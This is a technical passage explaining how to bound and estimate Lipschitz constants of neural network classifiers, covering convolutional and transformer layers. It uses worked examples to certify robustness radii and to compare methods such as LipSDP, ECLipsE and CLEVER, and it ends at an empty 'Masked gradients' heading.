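A more accurate method uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. If the layer uses circular padding, which treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined, a wave of any frequency comes out with the same frequency, and only the amounts in the different channels change. At each frequency, the layer therefore acts as a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) computes all of a layer's singular values this way. Delattre describes the method as exact but too slow for large filters.

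The Fourier method still uses far fewer entries than the full matrix. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels in and out, the layer's full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. The Fourier method replaces it with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, which have about 4.2 million entries in total. Delattre runs Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel and takes the largest result, which is an upper bound after any number of iterations.

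Most image classifiers pad the image with zeros instead of joining its edges, so the norm calculated for circular padding can be too small. For example, for a row of three pixels and the kernel (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, the norm is √3 ≈ 1.73 with circular padding but 1.80 with zero padding. The kernel stretches a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 the most, by a factor of 2, but this wave doesn't fit into three pixels with joined ends, so the circular calculation leaves it out.

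The maximum over all frequencies, including those that do not fit the image, is a valid upper bound for both kinds of padding. In our example this maximum is 2. To avoid searching a continuous range of frequencies, Delattre keeps the usual grid and multiplies the result by a correction factor of

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), where α = 2^t · ⌊k/2⌋ / n.

Here k is the kernel's width, n is the image's width, t sets the number of Gram iterations, and ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. The image must be wide enough for α to be less than 1. For a 3 × 3 kernel with t = 3, the factor is 1.005 on images 224 pixels wide and 1.04 on images 32 pixels wide.

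A convolution with stride s computes only every s-th output in each direction. Omitting outputs cannot increase the norm of a change in the output, so the spectral norm of the same convolution with stride 1 is still an upper bound.

### Pooling and batch normalisation

Average pooling replaces each block of pixels with its mean. For separate 2 × 2 blocks, each output has four weights of 1/4, which form a vector of length 1/2, so the layer's constant is 1/2. Using 1 instead would keep the bound valid but double it.

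Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. This value can't change by more than the largest change to any pixel in the block, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 if the blocks are separate. If they overlap, one pixel can be the largest in several blocks. With 3 × 3 blocks spaced two pixels apart, a pixel can be the largest in four blocks, so raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1, and the constant is √4 = 2. A program that assigns every max pooling layer a constant of 1 therefore uses a value that is too low for this design.

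Batch normalisation rescales each channel. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At test time it uses a stored mean and a stored variance v, so it is a fixed linear layer that multiplies each channel by g/√(v + ε), where g is a learned scale and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of this multiplier across channels. With g = 1, v = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the multiplier is about 95, so a single channel that hardly varied in training can make the product bound too loose to be useful.

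Merging the batch normalisation multipliers into the preceding linear layer often tightens the bound, because a channel that hardly varies tends to have small weights and a large multiplier. For example, suppose batch normalisation follows W1 = diag(2, 1) and multiplies the two channels by 1/2 and 1. Bounding the layers separately gives 2 × 1 = 2, but the merged matrix is diag(1, 1), which has norm 1.

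### Why the product is loose

The product bound is exact only if one input direction can receive the maximum stretch at every layer. This usually fails because the direction in which one layer's output changes most differs from the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. In the running network, W1 stretches (1, 0) the most and sends it to (2, 0). The row difference (1, −1) is most sensitive to changes along (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to that output. No input direction receives the maximum stretch from both, so the largest combined stretch is 2.24, along (2, −1), while the product bound is 2.83.

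ReLU loosens the product bound further. A ReLU network is linear within a region where the same units stay active, and its matrix there is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive units' rows set to zero. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the network's exact Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these products. The product bound is computed as if every unit were active, even if no input can activate them all.

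A tiny network with one input x and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows this effect in isolation. The output always equals x, so the exact constant is 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The layers are perfectly aligned, so the whole error comes from counting two units as active when at most one ever is. If we connect ten copies in a row, the network still outputs x, but the product bound is 2^10 = 1,024.

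*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a result, restated by Luo and colleagues, that indicates how much misalignment between layers could matter in wide networks. If the main singular vectors of two successive layers point in independent random directions, then in high dimensions even the pattern of active units that preserves the most stretch preserves only about 1/π of the product of the two spectral norms. Ten layers have nine such junctions, so the product of all ten norms would be too large by a factor of π^9, or about 30,000. This is a rough guide, because the singular vectors of real networks are not independent and directions other than the main one also contribute when their singular values are large.

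The same paper's method, SeqLip, accounts for those other directions. At each junction, it multiplies the product bound by a correction that depends on the alignment of the main singular vectors and on the ratio of each layer's second singular value to its first. In the running network, the squared alignment is 1/2 and the ratios are 1/2 and 0, so the correction is √0.75, which reduces the bound from 2.83 to 2.45.

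Fazlyab and colleagues developed another correction, LipLT, which uses the fact that ReLU never decreases. It writes ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part is linear, so we can multiply the weight matrices on either side of it before taking a norm, and any misalignment between them lowers the bound. The |z|/2 part still needs the product of separate norms. For one hidden layer the bound is

½‖W2 W1‖ + ½‖W2‖‖W1‖.

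For the running network's margin, with (1, −1) in place of W2, this is ½ × 2.24 + ½ × 2.83 ≈ 2.53. The result can't exceed the product bound, since the norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms. In the network that outputs x, the two matrices are perfectly aligned, so LipLT gives 2 again. Fazlyab and colleagues designed the method to be fast enough to run during training and applied it to classifiers for small images.

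### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and others published in 2019, is slower but more accurate. It describes each activation by a limit on its slope, then looks for the best bound that follows from these limits together.

Suppose the input moves by δ = (δ1, δ2) in the running network. The values entering the two hidden units change by 2δ1 and δ2. Let e1 and e2 be the resulting changes in the units' outputs. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so e1 lies between 0 and 2δ1, and e2 lies between 0 and δ2. It follows that

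e1(2δ1 − e1) ≥ 0 and e2(δ2 − e2) ≥ 0.

The margin changes by e1 − e2. To prove that this is at most √5 times the length of δ, we can write the difference between the two squares as

5(δ1² + δ2²) − (e1 − e2)² = 5(δ1 − e1/2)² + 5(δ2 − e2)² + (e1/2 + 2e2)² + 2.5·e1(2δ1 − e1) + 10·e2(δ2 − e2).

The first three terms on the right are squares, and the last two are positive multiples of nonnegative quantities. The right-hand side is therefore nonnegative, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √5, which is also its exact value.

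A computer finds such proofs automatically. It searches for a multiplier for each hidden unit (here 1.25 and 5, doubled in the formula) and for the smallest number in place of 5 that makes the remaining terms a sum of squares. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. A version that takes less computation uses the same multiplier for every unit in a layer and gives 2.47 for the running network.

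| Method | Bound on the margin's constant | Certified radius at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| LipLT | 2.53 | 0.59 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| SeqLip | 2.45 | 0.61 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 2.24 | 0.67 |

LipSDP isn't always exact. The network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since its output equals x, but LipSDP gives 2, the same as the product bound. It limits the slope of each unit separately, so it allows both slopes to be 1 at once. The original paper also proposed a version with multipliers that link different units, but other researchers found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that using a separate multiplier for each unit avoids them. A guarantee based on LipSDP should therefore specify which version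 was used.

The main obstacle to using the semidefinite program is the size of its matrix, which has a row for every input and every hidden unit. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the matrix has more than 10,000 rows, and the solver must choose 10,000 multipliers. Standard solvers take time proportional to a high power of the matrix size, so they are impractical for large networks.

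However, each layer interacts only with the layers next to it, so the matrix's nonzero entries all lie in blocks near the diagonal. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) describe how their earlier method, ECLipsE, uses this structure to solve a small problem for each layer in turn. It carries each result forward to the next layer, so doubling the depth only doubles the work. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, while ECLipsE-Fast's are usually looser.

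### Bounds for a region

These methods can give tighter bounds if the input stays within a known region, because some hidden units can then never switch on or off. The usual procedure is to compute a range for the value entering each unit, and then to sort the units into three groups:

- If the range is entirely negative, the unit is always off and we can delete it.
- If the range is entirely positive, the unit is always on and we can treat it as linear.
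- If the range includes both signs, the unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1.

In a region of radius 2 around (−3, 2), the running network's input x1 is between −5 and −1, so the first unit is always off. After we delete it, the remaining weights are 1 and −1, and the product bound drops from 2.83 to 1, the exact local constant. Similarly, if x stays between 1 and 5 in the network that outputs x, the second unit is off, and deleting it lowers the bound from 2 to 1.

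Fast-Lip, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues survey, uses these groups to bound each entry of the gradient. It adds up the contributions from the units that are always on, then sets the uncertain units on or off to make the entry's absolute value as large as possible. Combining these largest values gives an upper bound on the gradient norm. The bound is loose when different entries reach their largest values with different units on, because there may be no single input that produces them all.

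Xu and Sivaranjani combine regions with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. At each layer, they use the bounds from earlier layers to work out how far the input to each unit can move. They use this to narrow the unit's range of slopes, then solve that layer's small problem. The running time still grows linearly with depth. In their experiments, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than traditional semidefinite methods, and its bounds were much tighter than global ones. For very small regions, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest any valid bound can be. They also give a variant that uses only formulas and is tighter than ECLipsE-Fast.

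These gains shrink as the region grows, because more units become uncertain. We also have to calculate a new regional bound for each input we want to certify, whereas one global bound covers them all. Global bounds are therefore more convenient in training, where the weights change at every step.

### Computing the exact constant

In principle, we could find a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant by checking every pattern of active units that inputs can produce. A layer of 100 units has 2^100 conceivable patterns, but how many actually occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, which is few enough to check easily. With d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly as the d-th power of the number of units, which is too many to check for an image with thousands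 of pixels.

Complexity theory suggests that no method can be fundamentally faster on every network than checking the regions one by one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" means running in time at most a fixed power of the problem's size. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to other norms and shows that the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time if a standard conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is true.

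Computing the Lipschitz constant can be hard even for simpler networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider networks that add up ReLU units with positive weights. Finding the lowest output of such a network is easy because the function is convex, but computing its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is still NP-hard. The problem also remains hard for deep networks with only one input, since each layer can double the number of linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that for these networks it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%.

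With more layers and inputs, approximation becomes much harder. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis, that the error factor any fast algorithm can guarantee for the 1-norm or infinity-norm constant must grow almost in proportion to the network's size. For networks with two hidden layers, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* reports that approximation within any factor at all is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast method that gives valid upper bounds must therefore be extremely loose on some networks.

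These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier. For example, LipSDP found the exact constant of the network in the running example. We can also check how loose an upper bound is by comparing it with the gradient norm at any input, because the true constant lies between the two. If they are close, a better method would tighten the bound only slightly.

The Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly for small networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several methods, all of which can take exponential time. Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU unit by a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and searches for the combination with the steepest slope. Branch and bound divides the input region into pieces, computes an upper bound for each, discards every piece whose bound is below a slope already found,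 and divides the rest further. If it runs out of time, the largest remaining bound is still a valid upper bound for the whole region.

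## Bounds for transformer classifiers

Most text classifiers, and many image classifiers, are now transformers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, each standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. A standard attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant, so the product bound for a transformer is infinite. To get a finite bound, we have to limit the norms of the token vectors or change the attention layer.

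### Why attention has no global constant

For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by a learned matrix V. The weights for token i come from its scores with every token j:

score(i, j) = (Q xi)·(K xj) / √k,

where Q and K are learned matrices with k rows. Softmax converts the n scores for token i into n weights that add up to 1. If the weights were fixed, the layer would be linear and its constant would be finite. But the scores are products of two tokens, and the resulting weights multiply the tokens again, so the slope can grow with the square of the tokens' size.

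Two tokens are enough to show this. Let each token be a single number, with x1 = 0 and x2 = t, and set Q = K = V = 1. Both scores for the first token are 0, so both weights are 1/2 and the first output is t/2. Now raise x1 to a small number s:

1. The second token's score exceeds the first's by about st.
2. The second token's weight rises by about st/4, because the sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4.
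3. The tokens are about t apart, so this shift in weight raises the output by about st²/4. The first token's own rise, at weight 1/2, adds s/2.

The slope is therefore t²/4 + 1/2. It is 1.5 when t = 2, 25.5 when t = 10 and about 2,500 when t = 100. With t = 10, moving x1 from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 5 to 7.32.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses the same situation in its general proof. A token at zero gives equal weight to every token, and its slope includes a term proportional to the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit. The result holds for every p-norm, even with biases added to the queries and keys.

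Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores two tokens by minus their squared distance and requires Q and K to be equal. In the two-token example, the score becomes −(x1 − x2)², and the slope of the first output in x1 never exceeds about 1.30, however large t is, because a distant token gets almost no weight and so cannot shift the average much. The bound they proved for the whole layer still grows with the number of tokens, roughly as √n log n in the Euclidean norm.

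### Bounds for tokens in a ball

Ordinary attention has a finite constant if no token is longer than some limit R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the constant is then at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

The bars denote spectral norms, and the distance between two inputs is the Euclidean length of the change in all n tokens together. For large tokens, the bound grows as R² and as √n. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 it gives:

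| Longest token R | n = 2 | n = 100 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 520 | 3,470 | 7,840 |
| 30 | 4,680 | 31,200 | 70,600 |

The last row is the realistic one for some models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) gives a length of about 30 for the longest embedded vectors in BERT-base, an older language model.

The √n growth is unavoidable up to a sequence length that depends on R and the eigenvalues of A. In one dimension with A = 1, this length is 1 + exp(R²/4), which is over 70 billion tokens for R = 10 but only two for R = 1. For longer sequences, a bound by Geshkovski and others does not depend on n at all:

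‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

With R = 1 and both norms equal to 1, this bound is 29.6, which is lower than the first bound for sequences of 59 or more tokens. Raising R to 10 increases it to about 10^89. Castin and colleagues showed that any bound that holds for every sequence length must have this exponential growth.

The R² growth comes from unusual inputs. In the two-token example, the slope is 25.5 at (0, 10), but at (1, 10) the second token gets 99.99% of the first token's attention weight, and the slope of the first output in x1 falls to 0.009. Castin and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of tokens, as the tokens become very large, the local constant stops growing with R except on a set of inputs with zero volume. They also measured slopes in BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the local constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a text 16 times longer had about twice the constant. On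 inputs built to be as sensitive as possible, it grew as √n, so the same increase in length would make it four times larger. A certificate has to cover these worst-case inputs if they fall within its radius, even though ordinary text is less sensitive.

### A bound that uses the attention weights

The ball bound ignores the weights that the layer actually computes for an input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound on the layer's slope at a given input that includes them:

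‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m).

Here X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and m is the largest response of any token's weights to a change in its scores. For a token whose two largest weights are p1 and p2, this response is at most p1(1 − p1 + p2). The response reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the weight or when many tokens share it evenly.

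The two inputs from the example show how much the weights matter:

| Tokens | Steepest slope of the layer | Bound from the weights | Ball bound, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 25.5 | 101 | 520 |
| (1, 10) | 1.41 | 1.46 | 520 |

In the worst case, the new bound can grow faster with n than Castin and colleagues' bound, but Yudin and colleagues report that it was tighter on several vision transformers. They also used m as a penalty during training, which improved resistance to attacks on small image datasets.

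A local Lipschitz constant must hold throughout a region, so a value at one input is not enough. The input (0, 10) is at distance 1 from (1, 10), so any constant that holds within distance 1 of (1, 10) must be at least 25.5, and using 1.46 there would produce a false certificate. The ball bound covers a region of radius δ if R is set to the largest token norm plus δ. For (1, 10) and δ = 1, this gives 629. Luo and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Hu and others that is centred on the input, but it grows as n(n + 1) and gives 1,465 here.

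### Layer normalisation

Most transformers apply layer normalisation before each attention layer, which keeps the tokens in a ball of radius R. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Before the scale and bias, every output has length √d, where d is the number of entries, so R depends only on the learned parameters.

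The resulting bound is finite but can be very large. For d = 768, the length is √768 ≈ 27.7. If the scales are 1, the biases are 0 and ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the ball bound for 512 tokens is about 60,200. Multiplying the constants of twelve such layers gives a bound of more than 10^57.

Layer normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant. It divides by each token's standard deviation, and Brau and colleagues point out that the gain grows without limit as a token's variance approaches zero. For example, the tokens (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (0, 0.01, −0.01) are 0.014 apart before normalisation and 1.73 apart after it, a 122-fold increase. As in batch normalisation, software usually adds a small constant to the variance, which limits the gain. If this constant is 0.00001, the gain is at most 316. In a model with 24 normalisation layers, these layers alone could still contribute a factor of 10^60 to the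 Lipschitz bound.

A simpler variant, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean and rescales each token to length √d before applying the learned scale. Castin and colleagues note that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled weights, so their bounds apply to the attention step with R = 1. But the projection can magnify a small change to a token x by up to a factor of 1/‖x‖, so a bound for the two steps together also needs a lower limit on the length of the incoming tokens.

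### Training transformers with a fixed bound

Since layer normalisation causes this problem, one option is to remove it and control the size of the tokens through the weights. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this with four changes to an ordinary transformer:

- **Attention:** They divided the scores by the length of the query and key vectors instead of its square root. With this scaling, attention has constant 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1.
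- **Residual connections:** In place of x + block(x), they used a weighted average that gives the block a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of layers. A block with constant 1 then leaves the total constant at 1 instead of doubling it.
- **Activations:** They divided GELU by its Lipschitz constant, so the rescaled version has constant 1.
- **Weights:** After every training step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen value, σmax. One method, spectral normalisation, rescales the whole matrix. Another, spectral capping, shrinks mainly the singular values that are too large.

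Training used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so the cap can be guaranteed at every step. The bound calculation first limits the size of the activations at each layer, then uses these limits to bound each attention layer.

The smaller models had 2 million parameters and predicted Shakespeare text. One with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy, and its loss of 1.29 was lower than an ordinary model's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the ordinary model may not have been well tuned. The larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text, a classification task with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

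| Model | σmax | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 34.8% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

Matching the ordinary model required raising the Lipschitz bound to 10^264 and training on four times as many tokens. When σmax = 1, the activations never exceed size 1, so every attention layer has a small Lipschitz constant. Larger weights make the limit on the activations grow from layer to layer, which increases the attention constants too.

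A bound of 10^264 is too large to certify anything, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of around 10^−263, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The true constant is probably far lower. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This model therefore operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes, although the batch is only evidence about typical inputs.

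Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks because of the norm used to measure changes. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an RMS change of 1 in the logits allows a single logit to change by √50,000 ≈ 224, and the gap between two logits to change by √2 times as much. A bound of 10 on the logits therefore guarantees only that the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most about 3,200, for inputs measured in the same way.

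A different design has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to each token when the other tokens are fixed. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract a small multiple η of the attention average from each token and use the same matrix for the scores and the values. The slope with respect to each token is then the identity matrix minus η times a covariance matrix. This subtracts the variance that makes ordinary attention steep, and a small enough η keeps the slope's eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Changes to the other tokens have a separate constant, which is finite but depends on the input region. They prove that such networks can approximate any function that satisfies the same Lipschitz bounds, but the result does not provide a trained classifier.

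### From embeddings to edits

Score changes on text can be bounded even without a global Lipschitz constant. As Meyer and colleagues note, a language model has a finite set of possible inputs, so the embeddings are bounded and a constant for a ball that contains them is enough. The harder problem is that the distance between two embeddings does not give the number of changes to the text.

We can convert a certified radius into a number of token replacements. Suppose every permitted substitute for a token lies within distance D of it. Replacing k tokens then moves the whole sequence by at most D√k in the Euclidean norm, so a certified radius r covers k replacements whenever k is less than (r/D)². With D = 1, a radius of 2 covers three replacements. Halving the Lipschitz constant doubles the radius and so covers roughly four times as many replacements. The norm used by Newhouse and colleagues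 depends only on the token that moves furthest, so in that norm a radius larger than D covers replacing every token at once.

Insertions and deletions change the length of a sequence, so we cannot subtract the original sequence from the edited one. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) avoids this by treating a sequence as a distribution of tokens and measuring changes with the Wasserstein distance. Adding one token to a 99-token text then moves only 1% of the probability mass. However, a distribution does not record the order of the tokens. A model that depends on word order must therefore include each token's position in its vector, and an insertion then shifts the vector of every later token.

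Certification by edit distance counts changes to the text directly. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and others that extends the usual edit distance, the Levenshtein distance, so that each layer of a text classifier has a Lipschitz constant with respect to it. The margin's constant is the most the margin can change per edit, and a single run of the classifier gives a certified radius in edits. If the margin is 5 and the constant is 2, the radius is 2.5, so one or two edits cannot change the prediction. A radius below 1 certifies nothing because the smallest possible change is one edit.

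This unit is easier to interpret, but it treats all edits alike. Deleting "not" from "not good" counts as one edit, the same as correcting a typo. A sentiment classifier that keeps its prediction after any single edit would misclassify either "good" or "not good".

### Certified radii for transformers so far

Researchers have built several transformers with known Lipschitz bounds, and Furuya and colleagues cite work that uses such bounds to certify vision transformers. The certified radii remain small. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had used a transformer's own Lipschitz constant to certify it at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider the Lipschitz-bounded designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies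 of the input, does not need the transformer's Lipschitz constant, but it requires many runs per prediction and its guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

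## Estimates from gradient norms at sampled inputs

Upper bounds computed from the weights are often loose, and for a standard transformer the product bound is infinite. Gradients are much easier to obtain, since one forward and one backward pass through almost any trained network give the gradient of a margin at one input. We can therefore compute gradient norms at thousands of inputs and use the largest, or one near the largest, as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. This estimate tends to be too low, which can make a guarantee based on it false.

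### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs. A test set gives the slopes at realistic inputs, while random points in a ball around one input give an estimate of that input's local constant.
2. At each input, find the top class c and a rival j, and subtract the logit of j from the logit of c.
3. Differentiate this margin with respect to the input by backpropagation.
4. Record the gradient's length in the dual of the norm used for distances, for example the 1-norm for infinity-norm distances.
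5. Report the maximum, or a high quantile such as the 0.99 quantile, which is the value that 99% of the recorded norms do not exceed.

We must compute gradients with respect to the same inputs we use to measure distance. If we measure distances in the original pixels, we must differentiate with respect to the pixels before any rescaling. Batch normalisation must use its stored statistics. Using only the runner-up as the rival class leaves out every other pair of classes. To cover all pairs, we can compute the gradient of each logit and subtract these gradients in pairs.

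At a kink, the software uses a slope set by convention, and most libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. They therefore compute a slope of 0 at x = 0 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x and so has slope 1. The computed slope can also be too large. For x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is always 0, the computed slope at x = 0 is 1. Luo and colleagues describe the proper replacement for the gradient at such points, the Clarke subdifferential, which consists of the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. Random inputs almost never land exactly on a kink, but images with many black pixels can, and adding a little noise to them avoids the problem.

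### Why a sampled maximum is a lower bound

The gradient norm at any input is a lower bound on the true constant. If the largest norm in a sample is 1.8, the true constant is at least 1.8, and adding inputs to the sample can raise this bound towards the true constant but cannot lower it. The change in the margin between two inputs, divided by the distance between them, is also a lower bound.

A radius computed from a sampled maximum is at least as large as the one the exact constant justifies, and it may exceed the true distance to the decision boundary.

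The size of the error depends on how often sampling reaches steep regions. If a region has probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the running example, suppose only 0.1% of inputs have a positive x1. With 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance of missing all of these inputs, in which case the estimate is at most 1, although the slope is 2 or √5 wherever x1 is positive. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples.

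### Searching for steep points

We can search for large gradient norms by using gradient ascent on the input, instead of relying on random samples to find them. Luo and colleagues do this with Adam, a standard optimiser, to check their constants for activation functions numerically. The method needs second derivatives because it differentiates a gradient.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so they can't guide a search for larger gradient norms. The running network's gradient norm, for example, is 1 at (−1, 1) and at every nearby input. One remedy is to replace ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + e^z) during the search. The smoothed margin's gradient norm is 0.77 at (−1, 1) and rises as either input increases, so the search moves into the quadrant where both inputs are positive. We then compute the original network's gradient norm there, which is √5.

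The search still gives a lower bound, because it can stop at a local maximum. It may also end at an input unlike real data. Such an input counts towards the global constant but may be irrelevant to ordinary use, so a search for a local constant must stay inside the stated region.

Sampling at random in a ball is simpler but can easily miss steep regions in high dimensions. In a ball of radius 5 with 3,072 dimensions, a random point is typically only about 5/√3072 ≈ 0.09 from the center along any fixed direction. If the margin becomes steep only after a move of 0.5 in one particular direction, a random point has about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of getting that far. Half a million samples would have less than a 1% chance of including even one steep point.

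### Extreme-value fitting

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the part of the maximum that sampling misses. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for one input and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius R = 5 around the input and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
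3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative probability is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards, so a is the largest value it allows.
4. Use the fitted a as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by a, or R if that is smaller.

For a score that covers every rival, repeat the procedure for each one and keep the smallest result.

The fit relies on a theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. If the suitably rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms have an upper limit and this family has a finite end point. But the theorem does not guarantee that a limiting distribution exists or that batches of 1,024 are large enough to approach it, and the maxima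 of some bounded quantities have a limiting distribution in the Gumbel family instead.

ReLU networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Their gradient norm takes only finitely many values in a ball, so large batches all have the same maximum, leaving no spread to fit. For the running example network, almost every batch sampled from a ball of radius 1 around (1, 0.5) would have a maximum of exactly √5. If the steepest region is tiny, almost every batch misses it, and the fit reflects only the smaller gradient norms elsewhere.

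Weng and colleagues tested the fit of the reverse Weibull distribution with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and a proposed one. For nearly all images, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This is weak support because they had fitted the distribution to the same maxima they tested it on, and a good fit to the sampled slopes cannot reveal a steep region that no sample reached.

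Attacks give a more direct check. An attack searches for a small change that alters the prediction, and the size of any change it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so a valid certified radius cannot exceed it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, CLEVER's Euclidean score exceeded the change found by the strong Carlini–Wagner attack for at most 4% of images with two of the networks, and for 15% to 25% with the third, Inception-v3, depending on the target class. For a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, while the average change the attack needed was 0.262.

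The scores are more useful for comparing networks, although the agreement with attacks is uneven. These are the average Euclidean scores and attack sizes when any wrong class counts as a success; MNIST is a set of handwritten digits:

| Network | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 attack | MNIST score | MNIST attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.819 | 1.113 |
| Convolutional | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.721 | 1.500 |
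| Convolutional, defensive distillation | 0.130 | 0.285 | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| Convolutional, bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.833 | 1.337 |

On CIFAR-10 the two rankings differ only in the top two places. On MNIST the plain convolutional network has the lowest score but the second-largest attack size. The attack sizes are only upper bounds, so they do not show which ranking is right.

An older method, which Weng and colleagues call SLOPE, did far worse. It fits the slopes between pairs of random points instead of gradient norms. For the one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, it estimated an average distance of 7.85 to the runner-up class, while attacks succeeded at 1.13. In high dimensions, the line between two random points is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is much smaller than the gradient norm.

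### Masked gradients

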